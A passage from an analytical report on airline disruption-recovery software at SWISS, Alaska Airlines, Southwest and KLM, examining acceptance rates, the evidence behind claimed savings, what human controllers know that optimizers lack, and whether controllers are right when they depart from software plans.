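A count of rejected proposals would help, but it would also need careful interpretation. A controller might run the software three times with different settings and publish the third result, and the first two would then look like rejections. Davies and colleagues can tell manual changes from implemented proposals, but they don't report how often a controller edited a proposal before publishing it, or define what counts as a single change. The accepted changes affected about 61,000 flights, a quarter of all those SWISS operated, with an average of between three and four changes per affected flight.

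### Most of the savings came from planning ahead

By January 2025 the Schedule Optimizer had saved SWISS CHF 8.5 million in fuel and in landing, parking and handling fees, along with 14.7 kilotons of CO2. Davies and colleagues credit it with the vast majority of the whole system's savings, although it only plans the following days and doesn't repair disruptions.

Much of the savings comes from differences between aircraft of the same type. A new aircraft that has just had maintenance can be up to 10% more fuel-efficient than an older one. If the older aircraft is due to fly a long leg and the newer one a short leg, swapping them saves fuel even on a day without disruptions. Disruptions create more of these opportunities because a controller in a hurry uses whichever aircraft is at hand, and those assignments carry over into the next day's schedule.

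One controller used to spend a full shift every day preparing the next day's aircraft assignments, mostly making sure that aircraft did not miss their maintenance. That left little time for improvements, so the controller usually took the first workable plan and changed at most 20 rotations. The software regularly changes more than 100 at a time, over three days.

It also showed controllers the full operating cost of a flight for the first time. Before that, they could not have minimized cost properly however much time they had, so some of the savings may come from better information rather than better search.

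SWISS measures savings as the drop in operating costs after a user implements a proposed plan. This compares the plan with the existing schedule, not with what a controller would have achieved with the same cost data and more time. A controller limited to 20 rotations would probably have found only a small part of the savings, but nobody has tested this. The developers also believe the plans are more robust, for example because fewer crews have to change aircraft during the day, but they have no measurements and rely mainly on what users tell them.

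The record on repairing disruptions is much shorter. The passenger part of the IrrOptimizer has run only since February 2025, after the period that the adoption figures cover. With it, SWISS now rebooks passengers as soon as it is clear that their itinerary will fail, instead of waiting until they reach a hub such as Zurich. A passenger can then travel through a different hub and may avoid a night in a hotel. Davies and colleagues can't yet quantify the overall benefit, partly because passengers have several years to claim compensation. Their only estimate for a repair comes from a single comparison with one controller.

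The paper's savings totals also don't match. The abstract gives EUR 12 million and 14 kilotons of CO2, while the results section gives the CHF 8.5 million and 14.7 kilotons. Exchange rates can't explain the gap, since a franc was worth roughly a euro throughout the period, and neither can later savings, since INFORMS (2025) already gave the EUR 12 million figure on 4 February 2025.

The CO2 figures are nearly the same, so both totals probably include the same fuel savings. The larger total may add benefits from other parts of the system, but Davies and colleagues do not say so. The CHF 8.5 million is the safer figure because they state which optimizer produced it and which costs it covers. They also forecast that the system will save EUR 30 million a year once every airline in the group uses it.

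### Route suggestions at Alaska Airlines

An acceptance rate exists for a related kind of software. In 2021 Alaska Airlines became the first airline to adopt Flyways, a program from the startup Air Space Intelligence that suggests routes to the airline's licensed dispatchers.

Alaska Airlines dispatchers used to pick from a few standard routes for each pair of cities, usually about two hours before take-off. The Flyways software predicts the weather and the positions of other aircraft, and can propose a nonstandard route. A person would need 30 to 40 minutes to devise one, according to Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*.

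Alaska Airlines dispatchers still do their own analysis and choose a route. If Flyways finds a more efficient one, it alerts the dispatcher, who can accept or ignore the suggestion, as Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool* describes. The dispatcher can therefore compare the software's plan with their own. A SWISS controller looking at changes to 100 rotations can compare them with the existing schedule, but probably has no alternative plan.

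In a six-month trial, Flyways found a possible improvement for 64% of Alaska's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations, according to World Airline News' *Alaska Airlines and Airspace Intelligence announce first of its kind partnership* (2021). If each of those flights had one recommendation, about one mainline flight in five took a route the software proposed.

After the airline had put the system into regular use, Pasha Saleh, then Alaska's director of flight operations, gave Travel Weekly a higher figure, saying that dispatchers took the advice about half the time. Acceptance may have risen, as Alaska expected it to once dispatchers got used to the software. But Saleh's figure is a rough estimate, and the airline's more recent accounts give no acceptance rate.

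Alaska Airlines says the software's suggestions, offered for 55% of flights, saved more than 1.2 million gallons of fuel in one year. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports savings of roughly a million gallons a year. Either figure is less than 0.2% of the 750 million gallons the airline burned each year before the pandemic.

In *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* (Kahn, 2021), Saleh explains some of the refusals. Flyways may send an aircraft towards a storm that it predicts will clear before the aircraft arrives. A dispatcher who is less sure of the forecast will choose another route. Dispatchers also know that the FAA prefers certain routes and may reject more efficient ones.

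Neither reason shows that the dispatchers were right two times out of three. Alaska may be able to find out whether they were, because the software prompts dispatchers to explain why whenever they reject a route.

The rates from Alaska should not be applied to recovery optimizers, because choosing a route doesn't change which aircraft, crew or passengers are assigned to a flight. Flyways accounts for how Alaska's flights affect one another, but a dispatcher can decline one suggestion and the rest of the day's schedule still works.

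The parts of a recovery plan depend on each other. In the Zurich case, the cheapest plan sent aircraft B to Vienna and aircraft A to London. A controller who accepts the first half and refuses the second has a London flight with no aircraft. Rejecting one part often means finding a new plan, which takes time the controller may not have.

### Other large airlines

Most public information about other airlines comes from companies that sell or build the software. In July 2026 a GE Aerospace data scientist said that three major US airlines use the company's network recovery solver after large disruptions (CAPA, *GE Aerospace staff data scientist*). The solver takes in data on crews, flights and hotels. CAPA does not name the airlines or say how often their staff accept the solver's plans.

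Air Space Intelligence now works with Delta and United as well as Alaska, according to Rose. The FAA has also given the company an $875 million contract for software to manage traffic across US airspace. Officials say the software should help air traffic controllers rather than replace them.

Several airlines in the Lufthansa Group already use the SWISS system every day, and the group is introducing it at the others. In an early description, Lufthansa Group said that the planning experts at each airline would make the decisions. Christian Most, who leads the development of these tools at Lufthansa, describes the system as an addition to existing software that suggests options (Most, in *The beauty of complexity*). Both statements describe what the group intended, so they are weaker evidence than the figures from SWISS.

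The best description of an ordinary control centre is a few years old. *Integration of turnaround and aircraft recovery to mitigate delay propagation* (Evler, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff still ran the whole recovery process by hand. When a controller sees a flight cross a threshold set by company policy, such as a certain length of delay, they start looking for a repair. Each department draws up its own repairs, settling small problems internally and taking larger ones to the airline's network operations centre.

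Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) also found heavy reliance on manual work. None of these accounts describes software that carries out a recovery plan without a person's approval.

### Why the line falls where it does

At least four things affect how much an airline leaves to the software. The table compares three kinds of decision, using US rules for the route.

| | Route for one flight | Aircraft for the next few days | Repair of today's disruption |
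| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to decide | Up to about two hours | Hours, often overnight | Minutes |
| Undoing a mistake | File another route before departure | Publish a new plan | Difficult once aircraft, crews or passengers have moved |
| Legal responsibility | Captain and dispatcher both sign | The airline | The airline, with a veto for captain and dispatcher on safety |
| Who must act on it | Pilots, after FAA approval | Crews, mechanics, controllers | All of these, plus airport and passenger staff |

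Time pressure makes fast software more useful, but it also leaves the controller less time to check the software's plan. When a flight leaves in half an hour, software can compare thousands of options in a few minutes, and the controller has only the rest of the half hour to find out what is wrong with the plan.

This conflict mostly disappears at night, when aircraft are on the ground or on long flights with predictable arrival times. The schedule changes little while the software runs, so the controller can read the result before anyone has to act on it. There is still a lot to read, about 33 accepted changes for each published plan based on the SWISS figures, if nearly all of those changes came from the Schedule Optimizer.

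However, the savings at SWISS may exaggerate the importance of time. Google built the Schedule Optimizer first, and it is much simpler than the IrrOptimizer. Part of its lead comes from starting earlier, and the balance could change after a few years of using both.

How easily a bad decision can be reversed depends partly on what the software is allowed to do. The Schedule Optimizer isn't allowed to cancel or retime flights, or to cancel maintenance, so a poor plan only wastes some fuel or causes unnecessary crew changes. A controller can usually correct it in the next plan a few hours later.

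The IrrOptimizer may do all of those things, because a disruption sometimes leaves no alternative. In the Zurich case, a controller has until noon to reverse the decision to send aircraft B to Vienna. Ten minutes later, B is in the air and its place in the hangar is unused. Cancellations are even harder to reverse. An airline can reinstate a flight an hour after cancelling it, but by then some of the passengers will have left and the crew may be on another aircraft.

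The law affects route decisions more than recovery decisions. The eCFR's rule on dispatch releases requires a dispatcher's signature, however good the software is. Saleh told Skift (2021) that the airline did not need regulatory approval for Flyways, because a dispatcher can do the job even if the recommendations stop. An airline would find that argument harder to make if it had come to depend on its recovery optimizer and no longer had enough staff to repair a schedule by hand.

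Legal responsibility may also explain some of the refusals at Alaska. Dispatchers declined two-thirds of the suggestions in the trial, even though the suggestions save fuel and a route is easy to reverse before departure. The airline keeps the money saved by a shorter route, but the dispatcher shares the blame if the storm has not cleared, so caution makes sense whether or not the forecast is right.

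Familiarity also mattered. Bret Peyton, who runs Alaska's network operations control, told Rose that dispatchers were sceptical at first but came round fairly quickly once they saw results.

The people who have to carry out a plan also limit what the software can do. At SWISS, a controller has to review and implement every crew change, and someone has to tell the crew, which is one reason the IrrOptimizer penalizes crew changes. According to Evler and colleagues, control centre staff preparing a repair also have to contact organizations outside the airline, including the airport operator, ground handling companies and air traffic control. An optimizer can propose a new departure time in seconds, but the airline may still need a slot from one organization and a loading team from another.

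An airline may lose a lot by keeping ground handling decisions outside the software. Evler and colleagues reviewed existing recovery models and found that they almost entirely ignored what happens to an aircraft between landing and departure. People therefore still made the decisions about parking stands and extra loading staff, usually in a separate unit.

They built a model that included these options and tested it on a simulated airline with its hub in Frankfurt. For delays of around 30 minutes, it restored the schedule without swapping aircraft or cancelling flights. Instead, it moved aircraft to other stands, sped up ground work and rebooked some passengers, at a cost 49% lower than with a model that could only reassign aircraft. With longer delays, the saving was smaller but still at least 21%. These savings depend on ground teams being able to work faster when the plan requires it,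 and at many airports those teams work for another company.

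## What do controllers know that the software does not?

A controller can call the airport and ask whether the ground team can turn an aircraft round ten minutes faster tonight. The answer depends on who is working and what else they have to do. A recovery optimizer has only the minimum turnaround time that somebody entered. The ground team's answer is an example of informal knowledge, which is information relevant to a decision that is known to staff but missing from the optimizer's data.

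The evidence comes from a handful of researchers who watched controllers at work or gave them invented disruptions to solve. Most were studying how controllers make decisions, and none compared what controllers knew with the inputs of a modern optimizer. Their examples show what kinds of things controllers know and how people share this knowledge, but not how often it would change a plan.

### Researchers in the control centre

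In *Using Simulations to Investigate decision-making in Airline Operations*, Bruce and Gray report that their first attempt to study controllers' decisions failed. They gave six controllers at an Australian domestic airline a questionnaire to complete after each disruption or shift, and also observed and questioned controllers on duty. Controllers in the middle of a disruption could not or would not answer. Some disruptions lasted several shifts, so the researchers could not follow one person's reasoning from beginning to end.

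In a simulation study, 52 controllers from five control centres in the Asia-Pacific region worked separately on three disruptions of increasing difficulty, thinking aloud as they used a chart of an invented airline's schedule. A researcher followed a script, introducing maintenance failures or bad weather, and answered questions about crews, connections and repairs. Controllers who had once rostered crews tended to deal with crew problems first, and those who had worked in ground handling looked first at airport congestion. One man with two years' experience could not solve a case without his co-workers.

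Bruce (2011), in *Decision-making in airline operations*, reports on 52 controllers in six control centres, probably the same people despite the different count. He found that controllers distinguish between levels of considerations when making decisions, a step he thinks researchers and airlines both neglect. His book *Understanding Decision-Making Processes in Airline Operations Control* recommends training controllers to identify and classify these considerations. But a simulation of an invented airline can't bring out what controllers learn from experience at a real one, such as that the staff at one maintenance base are usually too optimistic.

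Learning what controllers know requires observing them in a real control centre. For *Airline Disruption Management: A Naturalistic Decision-Making Perspective in an Operational Control Centre*, Fogaça, Henriqson and colleagues (2022) studied the control centre of a large Brazilian airline with about 900 flights a day and just over 100 aircraft. Two of the researchers took turns on consecutive shifts, day and night, during four five-day visits, and observed for more than 240 hours. They also interviewed staff from every area of the centre, and eight experienced managers and specialists described step by step the hardest disruptions of their careers.

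The researchers identified 17 functions that matter in a disruption, from crew logistics to maintenance troubleshooting. The people performing some of these functions made local decisions without telling the controllers, so even the person with the best overview lacked some information. Fogaça and colleagues could not confirm Bruce's finding that controllers favour the problems of their former jobs. Both findings may be right, because Bruce tested people alone, whereas Fogaça and colleagues watched a team of six with mixed backgrounds.

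Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology studied US airlines in a similar way. Her *Contextual Inquiry of a Major US Airline Systems Operation Center* (2007) draws on 26 hours at an airline with about 700 aircraft. Its companion report, *Contextual Inquiry of a 50 Aircraft Regional Airline Systems Operation Center* (2007), draws on 35 hours at a much smaller one. *Airline Command and Control* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2007) draws on more than 80 hours at four airlines, probably including these two.

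In observations made about 20 years ago, operations managers knew what information was missing from their computers and whom to ask for it. They rarely used the optimization software they had, because it was often unsuitable for routine tasks. Some of these gaps may have closed since then.

### Facts that nobody has recorded yet

At the large US airline, the maintenance staff worked in a different state from the controllers. Only the maintenance staff seemed to know which aircraft were really available and which could cover another flight. The controllers had no practical way to work this out themselves, and on quiet days they spent a lot of time phoning to ask. Complicated swaps were hard to explain by phone, and Feigh saw frequent frustration and misunderstanding on both sides.

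The regional airline sent a mechanic to meet each aircraft on landing. A mechanic who found a fault often called the maintenance planners in the control centre, who worked out what the aircraft could no longer do and told the shift manager. Until somebody enters the fault, an optimizer will treat the aircraft as fit for any leg, and its plan may look cheap only because it uses an aircraft that can't fly.

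News from outside the airline can arrive in the same way. The Brazilian airline had its own staff in the government centre that manages the country's air traffic. They could learn that another company's aircraft was stuck on a runway before anyone else at the airline knew. Meanwhile, an optimizer would keep planning arrivals at that airport.

Controllers learn facts like these only minutes or hours before they reach the software. Once the fault the mechanic found is in the database, the software can use it as well as any controller can. But many recovery decisions have to be made before then.

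### A repair that may run late

A mechanic's opinion can matter even when it is too vague to enter as a fact. In an invented case, an aircraft is under repair. The database says it will be ready at 16:00, in time for its next leg. The controller has two plans:

- Plan A keeps the aircraft on its rotation. It costs €40,000 if the repair ends on time and €120,000 if it overruns, because the airline then has to make close-in cancellations.
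- Plan B gives the rotation to another aircraft now. It costs €60,000 either way.

If $p$ is the chance of an overrun, the average cost of plan A is

$$40{,}000(1-p) + 120{,}000p = 40{,}000 + 80{,}000p$$

This is less than €60,000 only if $p$ is below 25%. The controller only needs a good idea of whether $p$ is above or below 25%, and a mechanic saying "I wouldn't count on it" may be enough to tell.

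There may also be a third choice. Suppose the mechanics will know by 15:00 whether the repair will overrun, and switching to the other aircraft at that point costs €65,000 in all. The controller can start with plan A and switch only if the repair is going to overrun, at an average cost of €40,000 + €25,000$p$.

| Chance of overrun | Plan A | Plan B | Wait until 15:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | €40,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |
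| 10% | €48,000 | €60,000 | €42,500 |
| 25% | €60,000 | €60,000 | €46,250 |
| 40% | €72,000 | €60,000 | €50,000 |

An optimizer that treats 16:00 as a certain finishing time wrongly sets the chance of an overrun to zero, as in the top line of the table, and chooses plan A. It also leaves out the option of waiting for news, because waiting has no value in a model where the finishing time is already certain.

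The controller could correct the software by entering a ready time of 20:00, but the optimizer would then treat the overrun as certain and choose plan B. If the true chance of an overrun is 40%, plan B is better than plan A but still €10,000 worse than waiting. The data field accepts only a time, so the controller cannot enter the mechanic's knowledge as a probability.

An airline could instead give the optimizer an average from its records. Suppose one repair in five overruns. Plan A then costs €56,000 on average and looks like the right choice every time. But suppose the mechanic has doubts about a quarter of the repairs, and half of those overrun, compared with one in ten of the rest. If the controller picks plan B for the doubtful repairs and plan A for the others, the average cost falls to €51,000. Using the mechanic's doubts therefore saves an average of €5,000 per repair, even though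 half of the doubtful repairs finish on time.

A late repair does not always matter this much. In *Modelling and Simulation of Decision-making Processes in Airline Operations Control*, Belhadji (2016) used two of Bruce's scenarios to simulate a mechanical failure at an airport away from the airline's base. He varied whether the repair outlasted the spare time on the ground, the crew's remaining duty hours, or both. Spare time in the schedule absorbed some of the delay without any action by controllers. When the simulated controllers lacked information, they sometimes did unnecessary work or made expensive schedule changes they did not need. These results depend on the rules Belhadji gave the controllers, but they match the arithmetic above, in which an overrun is expensive mainly when it crosses a limit.

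### Doubts about recorded data

Bruce and Gray's researcher asked controllers, "why do you doubt the information provided by Engineering?" Their paper does not report the answers, but interviewees in the Brazilian study told Fogaça and colleagues that maintenance control occasionally passed on incomplete information or a wrong diagnosis. Estimates of how long an aircraft would be out of service were often imprecise, partly because staff struggled with technical manuals written in English.

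Flight status information had similar problems. When something went wrong during a turnaround, the airport team sometimes concentrated on the fault and forgot to tell the control centre. Interviewees attributed this to inexperienced staff at remote airports, where staff turnover was high. A flight with no reported problem could therefore be on time, or it could have a serious problem that the airport team was too busy to report.

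For an optimizer, doubtful data usually means a wrong number, such as a ready time or an expected departure. Software can detect some errors by comparing databases, as the SWISS system does. This doesn't work when an estimate is plausible but too optimistic and there is no second figure to compare it with.

The controller may not know the right number either. In the Brazilian control centre, people dealt with this by pressing maintenance and the airports for updates throughout the day. Much of what looks like controllers' superior knowledge may be a habit of checking.

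### How other people will respond

A recovery plan assumes that people will do what it requires. When bad weather closed several airports in Brazil, one captain chose to divert to an airport near the original destination. The choice made sense for that flight, because the passengers could have finished their journey by road. But the crew was close to its daily duty limit and would have had to rest there for 12 hours with no accommodation available. The airline also needed the aircraft at its hub that night for four more flights with another crew.

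The crew reported the problem to the crew schedulers, who told the controllers. The controllers asked the captain to return to the hub, which stranded the passengers but saved the later flights. An optimizer could have calculated the cost of each airport, but it would have had no way to predict which one the captain would choose, so its plan for the evening would have had the aircraft in the wrong place.

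When a storm closes several large Brazilian airports at the same time, every airline diverts to the few remaining ones that can refuel and park big aircraft. Three interviewees called the resulting overflow one of the hardest things to manage. An optimizer with data on only its own airline's flights may plan to use parking stands that competitors are about to fill. Controllers know about this competition for stands partly from experience and partly from their colleagues in the government's traffic centre.

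People can also do more than a model assumes. The Brazilian airline had a procedure called "priority operations", in which a supervisor asked most of the staff at a small airport to help with one late aircraft. Ticket sellers and check-in agents helped passengers off and on and tidied the cabin. This could cut up to ten minutes from a 30-minute stop. An optimizer with a fixed 30-minute minimum for stops would lack this option, and might cancel a connection that the staff could have saved.

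Controllers also need to know the procedure's limits. Some interviewees thought it worked only for small aircraft or flights with few passengers. It also took staff away from updating the flight information system, so speeding up one turnaround could leave the control centre with worse data about everything else at that airport.

### Costs that nobody has priced

The airline pays reserve crews whether or not they fly, so a model that counts only pay assigns little cost to using them. But the Brazilian crew schedulers preferred to extend the day of an arriving crew that still had legal hours left, and kept the reserves for as long as possible because they were hard to replace. An objective with no penalty for using up reserves is wrong, because the optimizer may then produce the cheapest plan for the present disruption and leave no reserves for the next one.

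Postponing maintenance has a similar downside. It frees an aircraft today, but several postponements can leave too many aircraft needing work at the same time. A penalty for each postponed check accounts for part of this harm, but it misses the extra harm from the fifth postponement in a week unless someone makes the penalty rise with each one.

An airline's priorities may also change during the day. At the large US airline, the operations manager told floor staff whether to favour delays or cancellations, and kept a list of flights with important passengers. The shift reports recorded whether aircraft or passengers currently had priority. If controllers receive such an instruction by word of mouth, the software may still use the old weights in its objective function.

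Some clever decisions don't depend on informal knowledge. Fogaça and colleagues describe an evening when controllers cancelled a punctual flight and sent its 100 or so passengers to a hotel. They had the aircraft flown empty to another airport, about an hour away, where it operated a series of flights that got more than 500 people to their destinations. An optimizer that allows empty flights and has sensible passenger costs could find the same plan, because the information it needs may all be in the ordinary schedule and booking data.

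### What tends to fail, and where

Staff at the Brazilian control centre looked especially for updates from airports that had caused trouble before. Feigh found that controllers at the US regional airline often called airport staff on mobile phones with urgent information, but many calls went unanswered because the people assigned to carry the phones did not always do so. A controller who knows the airports where staff rarely answer has a reason to avoid a plan that depends on reaching one of them in the next ten minutes.

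Without this knowledge, a model usually uses a wrong number, such as an average turnaround time that hides one slow airport. This is the easiest informal knowledge to replace with statistics, because an airline can calculate typical delays from its own records. But those records will be least reliable at the airports where staff forget to report.

Some failures reveal a constraint that nobody had thought to include. One of the Brazilian centre's first employees remembered a day when a communications failure left it able to receive information but unable to send flight plans and other documents to airports and crews. The airline had passengers, fuelled aircraft, crews in position and permission to take off, yet it cancelled several flights because their paperwork was not ready.

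Each person preparing those documents normally finished one set about every 12 minutes. At that rate, a plan that requires new documents for 60 flights creates 12 hours of work, or three hours for a team of four. A recovery model that covers only aircraft, crews and passengers would treat all 60 flights as ready to go.

In another case, the landing gear of a large cargo aircraft collapsed on the only runway at the airline's main hub, closing the runway for days. The control centre moved arriving flights, crews, mechanics and spare parts to smaller airports nearby and ran regular shuttles between them and the hub. An optimizer could have produced this plan only if somebody had already entered the shuttles as an option. The airline later made the arrangement a procedure at all its hubs, so a programmer could now look it up.

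### Unentered or hard to put into words

Much informal knowledge is easy to state but is missing from the program that needs it. In a study at a European airline, one participant said the control centre had a tool for finding flights to cancel, but it was not connected to the crew schedules. Controllers had to take its list to the crew schedulers and ask whether it was feasible. The tool lacked a crew constraint, although the information was already in another of the airline's computers.

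At the US regional airline, changes to a partner's schedule arrived by email, and the shift manager typed them in. Shift managers also entered maintenance checks by hand. Their software appeared able to import the checks from a text file, but nobody had shown the staff how. These are ordinary data-entry problems that can be fixed by connecting two systems or training staff for an afternoon.

Feigh and Pritchett (2006), in *Design of Support Systems for Dynamic Decision Making in Airline Operations*, add that the information an optimizer needs is often unknown, too imprecise or in a form that is hard to enter. For example, the mechanic can say that there is a 40% chance of an overrun, but the software has no field for that estimate.

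Controllers also know things that they find hard to explain. The best evidence of this comes from the European study with the unconnected cancellation tool, *Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control* (Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens, 2015). It tested ten controllers and five duty managers, about half of the airline's staff in those jobs. Each planned for an invented winter storm that would sharply reduce the airport's capacity, using the airline's live data and thinking aloud. Two expert colleagues later ranked the 15 plans.

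The researchers divided the transcripts into mental steps. Sometimes participants worked through a problem in order, from the present situation to its likely development, then to a goal and a plan. At other times they jumped straight from a feature of the situation to an action they recognized as suitable. These jumps made up 69% of the steps. Participants compared options in only 17% of their statements.

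Participants who reasoned step by step more often tended to produce plans that the experts ranked lower, with a rank correlation of −0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Richters and colleagues suggest that the successful participants broke an unfamiliar storm into familiar problems, such as crews running out of hours or an airport closing for the night, and recognized how to handle each. With only 15 people, the correlation is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and it was one of eight the researchers calculated. People may also reason step by step more often because they are already struggling, so the result does not mean that controllers should think less.

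An observer can't easily tell what a controller has recognized. The airline's managers did not understand why their staff made certain decisions. The airline also did not review decisions afterwards, so weaker controllers had little chance to learn from stronger ones. Participants varied widely in which constraints they noticed, and this seemed to depend on their earlier jobs, which included crew planner, cabin attendant and maintenance engineer. One controller's informal knowledge may therefore be unavailable to other controllers as well as to the software.

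Knowledge that is hard to explain can sometimes still be recorded. Fogaça and colleagues listed the strategies that staff at the Brazilian airline used most often, and the airline's representatives confirmed the list. The researchers rarely saw a completely new solution; staff mostly adapted or combined ones they had tried before. An airline could turn such a list into options for an optimizer, though it would still have to specify when each one works.

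What only controllers know changes as airlines add more of it to the software. Only people at the airport could once judge how long a passenger needs to get through passport control, but the SWISS system now includes passport checks and gate changes in its minimum connection times. Evler and colleagues similarly added faster ground handling to their Frankfurt model. Each addition also has to be kept up to date. If the airport opens more passport desks and nobody updates the minimum connection time, the software will reject connections that passengers could make, and the person who has noticed will again have information that the software lacks.

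### What happens when there is no time to ask

Controllers got most of the information in these examples through conversation, which takes time. Feigh and Pritchett (2006) describe how a manager on a quiet day may consult colleagues, develop several alternatives and choose between them, but on a very bad day may run the entire fleet an hour late.

Feigh and Pritchett explain the difference with a theory by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who distinguishes four ways of controlling a situation. With plenty of time, people look far ahead and compare options (strategic control). With less, they follow familiar procedures (tactical control) or react to whatever stands out (opportunistic control). In scrambled control, they choose their next action practically at random. Feigh and Pritchett cite two experiments in which time pressure pushed people towards the less orderly modes. Their application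 of the theory to airline managers was still a hypothesis, based on what they had seen in control centres.

On quiet days at the large US airline, maintenance staff could reject a recovery plan that would upset their own schedule too much. During major disruptions, the controllers made the final decision and largely left maintenance out of the discussion. Maintenance staff called only when they absolutely needed a change. This saved time but cut the controllers off from the people who knew which aircraft were available.

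A controller's advantage over the software may therefore shrink when the disruption is largest, at least for facts that other people have to supply. Knowledge from experience is less affected, because a controller who remembers that competitors will fill the nearest open airport does not have to phone anyone to find out. But tired controllers may fail to use what they know. One interviewee at the Brazilian airline said that after six hours of heavy disruption, colleagues arriving for the next shift could sometimes see solutions that the outgoing team could not.

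## Are controllers right when they depart from the software?

A controller can have information that the software lacks and still choose the worse plan. A mechanic's doubt about a repair helps only if the controller weighs it correctly and works out what it means for the other flights. Few airlines have published evidence on how well controllers do this, and most of that evidence is unfavorable to the controllers. Some of it comes from controllers who tested their own habits.

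### What Southwest's controllers learned from the Baker

Mike Baker was one of Southwest's superintendents of dispatch, the controllers who repair the airline's schedule. He believed software could help his colleagues learn from past decisions, but the airline lacked the real-time data to make it work. Five years later, a group of superintendents took up the idea with a team of software developers and named their tool the Baker in his memory, according to Deloitte's *Southwest Airlines Baker Group*.

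Until then, superintendents could spend hours working out a single repair by hand. By default, they ran every flight they could. They did not cancel full flights, because they assumed that this would hurt passengers most. Cancelling a flight also made a lot of work, since somebody had to tell customer service and the crew schedulers.

The Baker let controllers compare the effects of several repairs before choosing one. They found that cancelling a few flights early sometimes disrupted fewer passengers than running one flight late, and that following their instincts often led to worse decisions.

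In an example from Deloitte, an arriving aircraft has a fault. If Southwest delays the next flight to fix it, 260 passengers miss connections. The crew also runs out of hours one leg early and ends up at the wrong airports for its next shift. If the airline cancels that flight and the aircraft's later legs, 3,000 passengers are 20 minutes late, but everyone reaches their destination.

Deloitte leaves the choice open, but comparing the total delay helps. The cancellations cause 3,000 × 20 = 60,000 minutes of delay, or 231 minutes for each of the 260 passengers who would otherwise miss connections. Cancelling therefore causes less total delay if a missed connection delays the average passenger by more than about 3 hours 50 minutes, even without counting the trouble with the crew. Most people would also rather be 20 minutes late several times than lose half a day once, which strengthens the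 case for cancelling.

The superintendents knew their airports and crews well, but nobody can work out by hand how one cancellation affects thousands of other journeys. Software should be better than people at this calculation. Their mistake had little to do with informal knowledge, so it doesn't show that a controller is wrong to change a plan after phoning the hangar.

### How good is the evidence for the Baker?

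Southwest measured its progress by comparing three winter storms, each of which hit at least three major cities for an extended time. During Hercules, in 2014, the airline still tried to run every flight. By Thor, in 2015, superintendents had begun to cancel flights earlier, but they still took too long to close an airport and reroute its flights. When Olympia hit in 2016, they had the Baker optimizer.

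Deloitte reports that on-time performance in such storms rose by more than 200%, with fewer cancellations. The number of passengers delayed by two hours or more fell by 95% over two years. Passengers had often learned of cancellations two hours or less before departure, but by the end of 2016 some heard up to ten hours ahead. Across all flights, on-time performance improved by 2.11%, and Southwest cancelled 900 fewer flights than in a similar earlier period.

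FICO, whose optimization software the Baker uses, reports a much smaller improvement on bad days, with on-time performance 10–15% higher than in similar past events. That figure probably covers many days less severe than the three storms. FICO's figure for all flights, an improvement of more than 2%, agrees with Deloitte's.

Three storms are too few to separate the tool's effect from the weather's. One storm may have hit a busier airport, or arrived overnight when fewer aircraft were flying. There is also no comparison with another airline in the same storms. A rise of more than 200% means the on-time share more than tripled, so it must have started below one third. If Hercules was an unusually bad storm for Southwest, its on-time share would probably have been higher in the next two even if the airline had changed nothing.

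The tool also arrived after superintendents had stopped running every flight by default, a change they made between Hercules and Thor. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this change of policy, which needed no software on the day.

Both sources also had reasons to report success. FICO was announcing an award it had given Southwest for a project built on FICO's own product, and Deloitte presents the group as a model for other workplaces. The superintendents' admission that their old habit was wrong deserves more weight because it reflects badly on their own decisions, although they were also promoting a tool they had built. All these results predate Southwest's breakdown in December 2022, which was a much harder test.

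The evidence from KLM has similar problems. On a day when 3 aircraft in a fleet of 51 were unavailable, the airline's recovery tool took a few minutes to propose 42 aircraft swaps and a mix of short and long delays. The plan avoided cancellations and cut the number of delayed passengers by almost 40%, according to BCG, a consultancy that joins KLM in selling the airline's tools to other carriers. BCG does not explain how it estimated the number of delays without the tool. It also reports that KLM's managers previously had little idea how much value the control centre's decisions created, so they had no good baseline for measuring the software.

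### The $200,000 comparison at SWISS

Only one published case directly compares a recovery optimizer's plan for a real disruption with that of an expert whose role is stated. Shortly before SWISS officially introduced the passenger part of its system, a long-haul aircraft needed unexpected maintenance. A project member who happened to be in the control centre suggested comparing the software's plan with the controller's. Davies and colleagues report that the software's plan was more than USD 200,000 cheaper, although the controller had over ten years' experience.

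The estimate came from the system's own costing tool and included compensation, hotels, rebooking and the operating cost of cancelled flights. The software had searched for a low-cost plan under much the same rules that the tool then used to compare that plan with the controller's. If the search had been complete, no permitted plan from any controller could have scored better. But the search stops at a time limit, so the controller could have done better, though only by finding a plan that the software had missed.

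A formula shows what the comparison leaves out. Let $C$ be the cost of a plan according to the tool, and $E$ all the costs that the tool omits or gets wrong. With $h$ for the controller's plan and $s$ for the software's, the true difference is

$$\big[C(h) - C(s)\big] + \big[E(h) - E(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the reported USD 200,000. The second counts as zero in the comparison, whatever its real value. For example, if the tool assigns no cost to using up reserve crews, the comparison leaves out the advantage of a plan that saves them.

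The result still has some value. The controller's plan was cheaper only if the tool missed more than USD 200,000 of extra costs in the software's plan. That seems a lot for a disruption to one aircraft, especially as SWISS had calibrated the passenger costs with its own controllers.

The estimate also assumes that every passenger claims full compensation. If USD 150,000 of the gap were compensation and only 60% of passengers claimed it, the gap would shrink by USD 60,000. Davies and colleagues describe the costing tool as well calibrated, but a tool that is accurate on average can still be wrong about one plan.

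The optimizer's curse also skews such comparisons. When software chooses the plan with the lowest estimated cost, it tends to choose one whose cost it has underestimated. If ten plans would each really cost €100,000, and the software is equally likely to estimate each one €20,000 too high or too low, at least one estimate will almost certainly be €80,000. The software will choose that plan, even though it is no cheaper than the others. A controller who chooses a plan for other reasons doesn't favor underestimates in this way, so the comparison exaggerates the software's lead.

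A single case chosen by a project member can't show how often controllers are wrong. Davies and colleagues call it an anecdote, and they don't report which plan SWISS carried out or what it eventually cost.

### Overrides in shops

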